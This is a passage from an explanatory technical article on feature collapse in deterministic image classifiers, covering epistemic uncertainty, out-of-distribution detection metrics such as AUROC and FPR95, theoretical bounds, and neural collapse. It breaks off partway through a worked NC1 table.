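# Feature collapse in deterministic neural networks and its effect on epistemic uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs

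## Features, feature collapse and the two kinds of uncertainty

Feature collapse is a failure of neural-network classifiers in which inputs unlike the training data receive the same or nearly the same internal description as familiar inputs. A network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles may give a picture of a house number the same description as a truck. Every later step uses only that description, so the output doesn't indicate that the picture is unfamiliar. The name comes from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), by van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, who wanted a classifier that could reject unfamiliar inputs. Medical diagnosis and automated driving require such rejections because doubtful cases should go to a person.

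The problem most affects deterministic networks, which have one fixed set of weights and give the same output each time they receive the same input. An ensemble, meaning several networks trained separately on the same data, can show that an input is unfamiliar when its members' predictions differ, but it requires several times the computation. A deterministic network has no second set of predictions to compare, so any sign that an input is unfamiliar has to come from its one set of features.

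### A classifier in two parts

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with three colour values, so the input x is a list of 3,072 numbers. ResNet-18, a common network for such images, reduces this list to 512 numbers, and a final linear layer turns those into ten scores, one per class. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses this setup as its baseline.

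The layers before the last one form the feature extractor f, and the 512 numbers are the feature vector z = f(x). The last layer, called the output layer, usually applies a softmax, which exponentiates the ten scores and divides each result by the total, giving ten probabilities that add up to one. Some designs instead compute the distances from z to class centres, or the density of z under a distribution fitted to the training features. In all of these designs, the output layer receives only z, not the original input x.

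Training normally follows empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the weights that minimise the average loss over the training examples. With the usual cross-entropy loss, that average is

(1/N) Σ −log p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ)),

where yᵢ is the correct label of image xᵢ and N is the number of training images. The loss is small when the network gives high probability to the correct labels. The sum runs over training images only, so it places no direct demand on the features of an image from anywhere else.

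### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training examples do not remove it. An example from van Amersfoort and colleagues is a handwritten 3 that looks so much like an 8 that nobody could say which digit the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and in principle more data reduces it. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) defines it as ignorance about the model's true parameters. *JUCAL* (2026) separates the two kinds using the label probabilities p(y|x). Someone who knew these exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty about x, even if the probabilities were spread over several classes.

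Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, give working definitions of the two kinds that suit experiments. Epistemic uncertainty at x is high when x is new and drops once x joins the training set and the model is updated. Aleatoric uncertainty at x is high when repeated labelling of x would produce different labels, and it stays high however many labels are collected. They add that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for in-distribution inputs, those drawn from the distribution that produced the training data. If that distribution would never generate a certain image, the image has no distribution of labels that could be ambiguous.

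The division depends on the model, though. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that full knowledge of a coin's physical state would allow better-than-chance predictions of a toss, so the uncertainty in this standard example of chance would then count as epistemic. The 2026 survey calls the split a modelling convention and says the label can change with the model class and the feature set. The dependence on features matters for collapse because an output layer that receives only z cannot detect a difference that f has removed.

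### Splitting the entropy

Measures of the two kinds of uncertainty usually start from entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. For two equally likely classes, it is log 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

A Bayesian model keeps a whole distribution over weights w, given the training data D, instead of a single choice. Its prediction for x is the average of the predictions that the different weights make. Mukhoti and colleagues write the entropy of that average as a sum:

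H[Y|x,D] = I[Y;w|x,D] + E[H[Y|x,w]].

The left side is the total uncertainty about the label Y. The last term is the average entropy of the predictions made with each set of weights, so it is large when the individual models' predictions are uncertain. For in-distribution inputs, it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The middle term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the label of x by finding out which weights are right. It is large when plausible models make confident but conflicting predictions, and it is used to measure epistemic uncertainty.

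Suppose two networks fit the training data equally well, and an image might be a cat or a dog. One network gives the probabilities (0.99, 0.01) and the other gives (0.01, 0.99). Each prediction has an entropy of 0.056 nats, so that is also the average entropy. The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The mutual information is the difference, 0.637 nats, so nearly all of the uncertainty is epistemic. If both networks had given (0.5, 0.5), the average prediction and its entropy would be the same but the mutual information would be zero, so the averaged probabilities alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

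No one can compute the exact distribution over a deep network's weights, so practitioners sample. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, treats the members of an ensemble as samples and measures the mutual information between the predicted class and the member's index. Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that takes less compute, runs one network many times while randomly switching off some of its units. *Don't Collapse Your Features* uses 20 passes and applies dropout just before the last linear layer. All 20 passes therefore start from the same z, so this score also depends on the image only through its features.

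Mutual information has critics. In their paper on *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty estimation, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) list alternatives based on variance and distance, and cite work by Wimmer and colleagues showing that mutual information violates several properties desirable in a measure that separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Kirsch defends mutual information, arguing that it captures what could be learned from more data, and points to good empirical results. It remains the standard choice in deep learning.

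### What a single network leaves at zero

When a network has one fixed set of weights, averaging over weights leaves its prediction unchanged. The entropy of the average prediction therefore equals the average entropy, and their difference, the mutual information, is zero for every input, whether it is a clear photograph of a cat or a house number. Because this follows from the definition, changing the architecture or the training data cannot alter it while the network keeps one set of weights.

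Because of this zero, the formula cannot divide a single network's softmax probabilities into an epistemic and an aleatoric part, and Kirsch concludes that ordinary networks cannot easily tell the two apart. According to Hofman and colleagues, an ordinary classifier maps x to one distribution over labels, but representing both kinds of uncertainty requires a second-order predictor, which returns either a set of label distributions or a distribution over them.

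But the zero carries no information about the features. If the feature vector of a house number lies far from those of all the training images, a distance or density score can show this in one pass through one network. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that such scores behave as epistemic uncertainty should, because a new point is far from the training features and the distance shrinks once the point is added to the training set. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2022) calls the methods built on this idea deterministic uncertainty methods, and the *probly* package classifies two of them as "direct" quantification, separate from its second-order predictors. A single deterministic network therefore cannot represent epistemic uncertainty through mutual information, which is necessarily zero, but whether it can do so through a distance or density score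 depends on what f preserves.

### Exact and approximate collapse

Let x be an in-distribution input and x′ an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one drawn from a different distribution. Collapse is exact when f(x′) = f(x). Then s(f(x′)) = s(f(x)) for every function s, so no probability, distance, density or other score computed from the features can separate the two inputs, even if a better output layer is fitted afterwards.

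Researchers generally use the term "feature collapse" more loosely. Van Amersfoort and colleagues originally defined it as mapping OOD data to in-distribution feature representations, and Mukhoti and colleagues describe it as mapping OOD data to in-distribution regions of the feature space. In this looser sense, f(x′) need not equal the features of any one training image, but only lie about as close to familiar features as those lie to one another. A sufficiently sensitive score could in principle detect any difference that may remain, though it would risk also reacting to ordinary variation among familiar inputs. The proof of impossibility covers only exact collapse, whereas approximate collapse varies in degree and its extent has to be measured.

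*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect in a small two-dimensional experiment. The researchers trained an unconstrained network to separate two round clouds of points, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network squeezed the plane almost into a line, and one grid point from an area with no data landed on top of one of the classes. A second network, constrained to roughly preserve distances, kept that point away from both classes.

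Postels and colleagues define feature collapse partly by its cause: a model trained to discriminate between classes can discard much of the information in its input, and OOD inputs then collapse onto familiar features. They say this makes detection from high-level features impossible, which is true of complete collapse but too strong for partial collapse. Classifiers are also largely meant to discard information. For example, most users would want a network to give a photograph of a cat the same features at noon and at dusk, even though this discards information about the light. Merging two inputs is a fault only if someone needed the second one flagged.

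Several neighbouring terms invite confusion:

- Neural collapse is the tendency, late in training, of all training examples of a class to share nearly one feature vector. It concerns familiar inputs, and it need not hurt detection: if a house number lands far from all ten tight clusters, it is easy to spot. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), which adapts van Amersfoort's term to networks trained on a single domain of images, cites work by Liu and Qin in which collapsed class means yielded directions that helped to pick out OOD inputs.
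- Representation collapse belongs to self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled images, often by giving two altered copies of one image similar features. A network can satisfy that demand trivially by giving every image the same features. Such a network is useless for classification, so the fault shows up at once. Feature collapse can leave accuracy on familiar inputs untouched, and van Amersfoort and colleagues note that it may even improve it.
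- Epistemic uncertainty collapse is Kirsch's term for shrinking disagreement. He grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into sub-ensembles and compared the averaged predictions of the groups. As the groups grew, their averages converged and the mutual information on foreign images fell. This happens in the predictions and requires no two inputs to share features.

### New classes, changed appearance

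Researchers test for the failure by giving a trained network a mix of test images from its own dataset and images from another, computing an uncertainty score for each image, and checking whether those from the other dataset score higher. Hofman and colleagues describe this test as a common proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, but how good a proxy it is remains disputed. The result also depends heavily on which outside images are used.

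Test images can differ from the training data in two ways. Under semantic shift, they show classes that the training set lacked. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) give the example of a network trained on photographs of dogs that receives drawings of dogs. Most work on OOD detection targets new classes, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). The field has no settled view on how to treat covariate shift. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) observe that benchmarks either leave out covariate-shifted images or count them as OOD, and object that the second practice contradicts the aim of generalising beyond the training data. If a classifier can label drawings of dogs correctly, a detector that rejects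 them all discards correct predictions.

Researchers also sort OOD data into near and far. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, near sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far sets also differ in appearance. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also contain small photographs of objects. The far sets include handwritten digits, textures and SVHN, a collection of house-number digits cropped from Google Street View. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) makes similar distinctions by treating visual similarity to the training set separately from similarity in meaning.

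Valdenegro-Toro instead defines near and far by distance in feature space, which is a problem for studying collapse. If the distance is measured in the features of the network under test, a house-number image whose features collapse onto those of the training data counts as near, however odd it looks, and the benchmark hides the failure it should reveal. Defining near and far by class and appearance avoids this problem.

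*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detection methods and found that unfamiliar datasets are generally harder to detect when they are close to the training data. Slight changes of appearance are harder still. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested detectors for networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, against two datasets that closely resemble it. Most methods scored between 54 and 59 on a scale where 50 is chance. On larger shifts, the best methods, which measure distances between features, scored 85 to 87.

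CIFAR-10 against SVHN is the most common pair in the literature on feature collapse. Both datasets consist of 32-by-32 colour images, so the same network accepts either, and they have no class in common. In 2020 van Amersfoort and colleagues called the pair notably difficult, but *OpenOOD* now classifies SVHN as far from CIFAR-10. Results from Mukhoti and colleagues support that classification. Using the output entropy of a plain softmax network, they obtained average scores over 25 training runs of 94.4 on SVHN, 89.4 on CIFAR-100 and 88.4 on Tiny ImageNet, on the same scale. A method that succeeds only on SVHN has therefore passed one of the easier tests.

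### Reading the scores

That scale is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, or 50 and 100 in papers that use percentages. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so it requires no threshold.

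Anyone deploying a detector has to choose a threshold. The second common metric, the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), sets it so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. This definition treats familiar inputs as the positive class, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does. Some texts, such as Valdenegro-Toro's, label OOD inputs as 1 instead, and the false-positive rate would then measure how often familiar inputs are wrongly flagged as OOD.

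Two scores can be close on one metric and far apart on the other. *OODD* (2025) reports both metrics for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by empirical risk minimisation. On the near sets, a score based on the largest class output before the softmax has an AUROC of 87.5, and a score based on distances to the nearest training features has 90.6. But 61% of the foreign images pass the fixed threshold with the first score, compared with 34% with the second.

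Both scores are computed from the same trained network, and its features held information about unfamiliarity that the largest class score did not use. A poor result from that score alone would therefore have been weak evidence of collapse. A good result is easier to interpret, because if any score computed from the features separates two sets of images, the features of those sets must differ. The 94.4 on SVHN already shows that collapse in an ordinary softmax network is far from total on this pair.

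The clearest failure on this pair of datasets comes from the 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues. They tested deep kernel learning, which trains a feature extractor jointly with a Gaussian process (a model whose uncertainty normally grows with distance from the data). One such model classified CIFAR-10 with 93.6% accuracy, but its AUROC against SVHN was 0.498, no better than chance. A version that constrained how much the features could distort distances reached 0.959. However, that version also used a different network architecture, and a second kind of deep kernel model reached 0.876 on the original architecture without the constraint. The first model's failure therefore cannot be attributed to the missing constraint alone. The way its Gaussian process was built and trained may have contributed.

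## How training for accuracy lets a network ignore parts of its input

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trace feature collapse to the training objective with a toy problem that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The inputs are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label y is the sign of x₁, either +1 or −1, except that noise occasionally flips it. x₂ has no effect on the label.

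Suppose the trained model receives the input (1, 1000). Here x₁ is ordinary, but x₂ lies a thousand standard deviations from its mean, so the training distribution would essentially never produce this input. The most accurate rule, sign(x₁), gives it the same answer as (1, 0).

### Why the best weight on x₂ is zero

Logistic regression, the simplest classifier trained with cross-entropy, shows how training arrives at this rule. It computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts it into the probability of the positive class with the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The derivative of the expected loss with respect to w₂ is

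−E[y x₂ σ(−y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))].

When w₂ = 0, the term inside σ no longer contains x₂. Because x₂ is independent of x₁ and y, the expectation splits into a product,

−E[x₂] · E[y σ(−y w₁x₁)],

which is zero because x₂ has mean zero. The expected loss is also strictly convex in w₂ (its graph curves upwards everywhere), so w₂ = 0 is its only minimum, whatever the value of w₁.

If noise flips about 12% of the labels, the best w₁ is close to 2. The table compares this ideal classifier with two others that put a tiny weight on x₂. All three give (1, 0) a confidence of 0.88.

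| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Score at (1, 1000) | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | positive | 0.88 |
| (2, 0.01) | 12 | positive | 0.999994 |
| (2, −0.01) | −8 | negative | 0.9997 |

The weights (2, 0) cause feature collapse. This model's only feature is the score, which is 2 for both (1, 0) and (1, 1000), so nothing computed from it can be used to tell that the second input is unusual.

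When the weight on x₂ is 0.01 or −0.01, the model fails by extrapolating arbitrarily. It becomes almost certain of one class, and the sign of a negligible weight determines which one. But the feature has not collapsed. Scores on the training data have a standard deviation of about 2, so 12 and −8 are six and four standard deviations from the mean, and a distance-based detector could flag both. This distance doesn't show in the probabilities because σ turns any large positive or negative score into near-certainty. ReLU networks can become overconfident far from their training data in a similar way.

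A weight of 0.01 is also realistic, because any finite sample contains some chance correlation between x₂ and the label. With 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the fitted w₂ is typically about 0.01 above or below zero. This error adds less than 0.00001 nats to an expected loss of about 0.46, so ordinary testing would not detect it.

### What no score can recover

When collapse is exact, so that f(x) = f(x′), every score computed from the features is the same for both inputs. This holds even when the output layer is trained on labelled OOD examples or when the score comes from an ensemble of output layers that share f.

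A detector can separate x from x′ only by using the raw input, an earlier layer in which the two still differ, or another feature extractor. More generally, processing an input into features can lose information about it but cannot add any. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies this principle, the data processing inequality, to OOD detection.

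Collapse is usually partial in practice, so we need a limit that depends on the degree of collapse. Let P be the distribution of features for familiar inputs and Q the distribution for OOD inputs. The total variation distance T between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of feature vectors. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

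A detector with a threshold flags some set of feature vectors. By the definition of T, the share of OOD inputs in that set exceeds the share of familiar inputs by at most T. A detector that flags a share u of familiar inputs therefore flags at most min(u + T, 1) of the OOD inputs. Averaging over all u from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(u + T, 1) du = 1/2 + T − T²/2.

For T = 0.5, the limit is 0.875. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) derive the bound for detectors of machine-written text in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* and credit it to Sadasivan and colleagues. The bound also applies to features because its derivation assumes only two distributions and a score.

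The best possible detector can reach the bound but doesn't always, although Chakraborty and colleagues say it does. It reaches the bound, for example, when a single feature is uniform between 0 and 1 for familiar inputs and between 0.5 and 1.5 for OOD inputs, which gives T = 0.5. Half of the OOD inputs then fall outside the familiar range, the other half are indistinguishable from familiar inputs in the same range, and the best AUROC is exactly 0.875. But if the features follow two Gaussians of equal width, again with T = 0.5, the best AUROC is only 0.83. In general, the best AUROC for T = 0.5 is between 0.75 and 0.875. Reaching even that score requires knowing the distribution of the OOD features, which is normally unknown in deployment.

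The bound also gives a minimum for T when the AUROC is known. If the AUROC is a, T is at least 1 − √(2(1 − a)). Mukhoti and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.944 for softmax entropy on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which implies a distance of at least 0.67 between the two sets of features. A low AUROC gives no upper limit on T, because the score may be poor. T also limits how low FPR95 can be. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs must also accept at least 0.95 − T of the OOD inputs, so at a distance of 0.5 it accepts at least 45% of them.

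### Indifference: the loss is the same either way

Training could remove x₂ from the features in two ways. The loss may be the same whether f keeps a direction or drops it (indifference), or the training objective may be lower when f removes variation within a class (pressure). This distinction matters in deeper networks, but logistic regression hides it because its only feature is also its output.

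Adding a separate feature extractor to the toy problem shows that the loss can be the same whether or not the features include x₂. One network uses f(x) = x₁ and an output weight of 2. Another uses f(x) = (x₁, x₂) and output weights of (2, 0). They produce the same probability for every input and have the same loss. But the first network maps (1, 0) and (1, 1000) to the same feature value, while the second maps them to feature vectors 1,000 units apart.

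*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) generalises this construction. If we append an extra quantity q(x) to any network's features and make the output layer ignore it, the predictions don't change, but the features now contain information that they may have lacked. Sevetlidis proves that the predictions determine a property of the features only if every admissible pair of feature extractor and output layer that makes those predictions has the property. So if the architecture has room for such additions, accuracy and loss can't determine whether two inputs collapse.

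An ordinary classifier such as a ResNet-18 turns 512 features into ten class scores, so the feature vector can move in at least 503 independent directions without changing the softmax probabilities. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) applies fixed random projections to such features, which can pick up information that the final layer discards. The paper cautions that the features may contain no extra useful information. Directions that the output layer ignores can therefore help a detector, because a distance or density score may still use them.

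Replacing the softmax with distances to class centres does not remove the problem, because the network still learns its features from the labels. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that a network trained with a distance-based loss can also ignore irrelevant inputs. In 2026, Valdenegro-Toro still listed feature collapse as a risk for their method, because the distance layer takes part in learning the features, and recommended regularisation to counter it.

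### Excessive invariance and shortcuts

Research on what classifiers ignore predates the term "feature collapse". In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an invertible network, which produces a final vector from which the input can be reconstructed exactly. The classifier used only a thousand entries of that vector, as class scores for ImageNet. The researchers combined the class scores of one image, A, with the unused entries of another, B, and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like B but had exactly the same class scores as A.

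The invertible network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a ResNet-18, so a weak classifier can't explain this. A gradient-based search also found such pictures for an ordinary ResNet-152, though with only approximately equal scores. The invertible network never gives two inputs the same full vector, so its invariance was entirely in the class scores. The pictures were constructed artificially, so they prove that such collisions exist but not that photographs from another dataset often cause them.

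Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to cross-entropy. Minimising it raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the labels and the class scores, and once some features predict the labels well, using others reduces the loss very little. They proposed an extra loss term that penalises any class information left in the unused entries, which forces that information into the scores. This addresses changes that matter to the class, but it would not stop the network from ignoring x₂ in the toy problem, because x₂ carries no class information.

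Training a classifier to withstand small perturbations can increase this invariance. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable to input changes that alter the true class but not the prediction.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a review by Geirhos and colleagues, popularised the term *shortcut learning* for a related behaviour. A network that can classify its training images by an easy cue, such as the background, may learn that cue instead of the object. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises this as a tendency to learn easier features whenever they are enough for correct classification. Unlike x₂ in the toy problem, the neglected feature, such as the object's shape, does predict the label. But once the background is enough, shape adds nothing to training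 accuracy, so the network can ignore it much as it can ignore x₂. The network may then miss a strange shape in a familiar setting.

### Pressure: removing variation within a class

Cross-entropy does favour class scores that stay the same when x₂ changes. The loss is a convex function of the scores, so if the scores for a given x₁ vary with x₂, their average loss is higher than the loss at their average (Jensen's inequality). This affects f only where the output layer uses x₂, and the effect disappears once the output layer has learned to ignore x₂.

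Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can continue the process. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and nothing restores a weight that no longer affects the loss. *Don't Collapse Your Features* used typical settings, with an initial learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005. Over its 100 passes through the data, a weight subject to decay alone would shrink to less than a thousandth of its original size. Normalisation layers, which rescale features inside the network, can undo part of this effect.

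Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, asked whether networks suppress irrelevant information or merely ignore it. They generated images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained networks to classify one of these attributes while the other two varied independently of it. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict all three attributes from its upper layers. The classifier predicted the irrelevant attributes less accurately than it did from an untrained network, but still above the chance level of one in seven, so training had partially suppressed them.

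They also found that training can suppress useful information. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, AlexNet, an early image classifier, favoured colour, and shape became harder to decode from some layers than it had been before training. Across the attributes tested, the network favoured whichever had been easier to decode before training. The tests used modest weight decay, so they don't isolate the effect of the loss. They also measured attributes that varied in the training data, whereas an OOD input may have a value that never appeared in that data.

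The strongest theoretical claim of pressure comes from *Domain Feature Collapse*. Its setting is a training set drawn from a single domain, such as microscope images of colon tissue. The paper divides an image into class features, which determine its label, and independent domain features, which mark it as a tissue image at all. It then assumes that training minimises the information-bottleneck loss

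I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where I is mutual information and β sets how much predicting the label counts. Keeping information about the domain raises I(x; z) and does nothing for I(z; y). Under this loss, the best features that still suffice for the label therefore contain no domain information. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) uses the same kind of assumption for training without labels. It proves that detection must fail if the learning objective is independent of the labels that define the familiar classes.

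The theorem's conclusion follows from a loss that includes I(x; z), but cross-entropy has no such term. Some researchers have claimed that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, compresses the input anyway. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, note that others have disputed this. They also point out that I(x; z) is infinite in the kind of network discussed here, a deterministic one with continuously distributed inputs and features.

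Adilova and colleagues studied about 500 networks with added noise, which kept the mutual information finite. Low mutual information did not reliably accompany tight class clusters, and under some training settings the correlation changed sign. One reason is that strong noise can lower the mutual information while the features stay spread out. Measured compression is therefore weak evidence about the geometry that distance scores depend on.

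The experiments in *Domain Feature Collapse* fit partial collapse better than complete collapse. With a classifier trained on colon tissue, 53% of images from eight outside datasets passed the FPR95 threshold when scored by largest softmax probability. (The abstract gives this figure for handwritten digits alone, but the detailed results give 38% for them.) Complete collapse would have let 95% through. A nearest-neighbour score on the same network's features let only 13% through, which implies an average total variation distance of at least 0.82. The features therefore retained most of the domain information needed for detection, but the softmax score did not use it.

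The loss of domain information looks more serious in a classifier of food photographs. Its softmax score accepted 64% of images from outside the domain and its nearest-neighbour score accepted 63%, compared with 0.6% for nearest-neighbour distances in the features of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a broad range of images. A better score might extract more domain information from the food classifier, and the paper acknowledges that its experiments do not show that none remains.

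Training can also apply this pressure deliberately through CenterLoss, an additional loss term that pulls each training example's features towards the centre of its class. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, adding CenterLoss raised classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC over three outside datasets from 0.948 to 0.937. A drop would be expected if removing variation within a class also removes information about unfamiliar inputs. But the effect is small, and the detector was trained on 5,000 SVHN images before being tested on other SVHN images, so the result doesn't cleanly measure how it handles unknown data.

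### Why collapse is not inevitable

Training constrains f only where there is training data. Consider a feature extractor for the toy problem with a single output,

f(x) = x₁ + max(0, x₂ − 10).

In training, x₂ exceeds 10 with a probability below 10⁻²³, so on any dataset anyone could collect, this function has the same outputs and loss as f(x) = x₁. But it maps (1, 0) to 1 and (1, 1000) to 991. Training is unlikely to find this function. The example shows only that the loss can't rule it out, and that features can be practically independent of x₂ across the training distribution yet change greatly at a value outside it. Similarly, a theorem about mutual information on training data doesn't by itself justify a claim about every OOD input.

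Training can also make a network learn features that are irrelevant to the label. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) analysed a two-class problem in which some features predict the label and others, the background features, are uncorrelated with it. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent learns both kinds, even with weight decay. A linear network learns only the features that predict the label.

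The difference arises because a ReLU unit that is mostly active for one class receives most of its updates from examples of that class. Those examples also contain background features, which have a positive average in this model, so each update adds some background to the unit's weights. In a linear network, every example contributes to a unit's updates, and the background parts of the two classes cancel on average, much as the gradient for w₂ did in logistic regression.

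Zhang and colleagues treat the network's dependence on the background as a fault, because the network misclassifies inputs when the background changes. The same dependence could help detection, because a network whose features respond to the background has at least some chance of detecting an unusual background. Their proof covers a simplified model and does not measure detection, but it shows that training for accuracy need not erase everything unrelated to the label.

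### Whether an ignored value should raise an alarm

Even in the toy problem, whether (1, 1000) should be flagged depends on what x₂ represents. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give two examples. A doctor would want to know about a wildly abnormal x₂ if the inputs were medical measurements, but the model should ignore x₂, however extreme, if it were the temperature on the surface of a distant planet.

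The training data could be numerically identical in both cases. Any training objective or uncertainty score that depends only on those numbers would then be the same for both, so distinguishing them requires knowledge of what the inputs mean.

An alarm is arguably warranted in the medical example because the training data covered only the normal range of x₂. A blood value that has no bearing on a diagnosis between −3 and 3 standard deviations might change the diagnosis at 1,000. This uncertainty is epistemic in the usual sense, because a few labelled patients with extreme values would reduce it. For the planet, background knowledge already rules out any effect, so collecting such examples would teach us nothing about the diagnosis.

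A detector that flags every unusual feature of an input can raise many false alarms. If it monitors 100 independent quantities that are all irrelevant, and ordinary inputs exceed the limit for each one once in a thousand cases, it will flag nearly 10% of ordinary inputs. Sensitivity can also make classification harder, as van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge, because the features must then represent changes that have nothing to do with the label. Their method uses a gradient penalty to make the network respond to changes in its input, but it keeps convolutional layers, which build in the assumption that an object's position in the image doesn't matter.

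People can disagree about the right label for an image too. *Domain Feature Collapse* gives the example of a model that labels Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores the colour. In a palaeontology database, that would be a mistake worth catching, but many users of a general photo search would call the label correct.

Designers can specify in advance which quantities must not collapse. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) does this for a system that estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway. It classes sideways offset and heading as content, which the network must represent faithfully, and time of day and the runway's location as style.

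Valentin then proposes a direct test for collapse. The developer removes the most extreme 10% of examples at each end of one content variable, retrains the network on the rest, and finds an interval that contains 98% of its outputs for that variable on this remaining data. The network passes if no more than 2% of its outputs for the removed examples fall inside the interval. If features had collapsed, many more would fall inside, because extreme values would produce the same outputs as ordinary ones. The test can cover only variables that someone has listed and can measure, so a network could pass for all of them and still ignore some other variable.

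## How training pulls the features of each class together

Training usually continues after a network labels every training image correctly, and the weights keep changing because the loss is still above zero. If the network gives an image's correct class a probability of 0.99, that image adds about 0.01 nats to the cross-entropy, and raising the probability to 0.999 cuts this to about 0.001 nats. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that the features of the training images settle into a simple, symmetrical arrangement during this late phase, a process they called neural collapse. It shows how far training can go in removing variation within a class, but researchers disagree about whether it makes unfamiliar inputs harder or easier to detect.

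### Four changes late in training

Papyan and colleagues describe four changes that happen together:

1. The features of each class's training images draw closer to their average, the class mean, until almost no variation within the class is left.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out until every pair forms the same angle. With C classes, the cosine of that angle approaches −1/(C − 1), the lowest value that all pairs can share. Two class means end up pointing in opposite directions, three form angles of 120 degrees, and ten form angles of about 96 degrees.
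3. The last layer has one weight vector per class, and these vectors come to point in the same directions as the class means.
4. The network's prediction becomes the class whose mean is nearest to the feature vector.

The last two changes follow from the first two. Papyan and colleagues prove this for a last layer that is optimal for its features, in either a least-squares or a largest-margin sense. The step from aligned weights to the nearest mean takes one line. For a feature vector z and a class mean μ, both measured from the overall mean,

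‖z − μ‖² = ‖z‖² − 2⟨z, μ⟩ + ‖μ‖².

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and so is the last term when the means have equal length. The nearest mean is then the one with the largest inner product ⟨z, μ⟩. A last layer whose weights align with the means ranks the classes by this product, so it selects the class with the nearest mean even when that mean is very far away.

The evidence came from 480 models, covering three network designs and seven image datasets. Most models trained for 350 passes through the data. Complete collapse takes training this long, but *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the trend towards it appears well before that point, so in practice neural collapse is a matter of degree.

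### Measuring the spread within classes

The usual measure of the first change, NC1, compares the variation within classes with the variation between them:

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C.

Σ_W is the covariance of the training features around their class means, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse because ten class means can vary along at most nine directions in a ResNet-18's 512-dimensional feature space. A lower NC1 means stronger collapse.

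Suppose a network has a single feature and is trained on two classes with two images each. With only one feature, both covariances are ordinary variances. The class means stay at −4 and 4 throughout training.

| Stage of training | Class A features | Class B features | Variance within classes | Variance between classes | NC1 | Within-class share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | −7, −1 | 1, 7 | 9 | 16 | 0.28 | 36% |
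| Later | −4.1, −3.9 | 3.9, 4.1 | 0.01 | 16 | 0.0003 | 0.06% |

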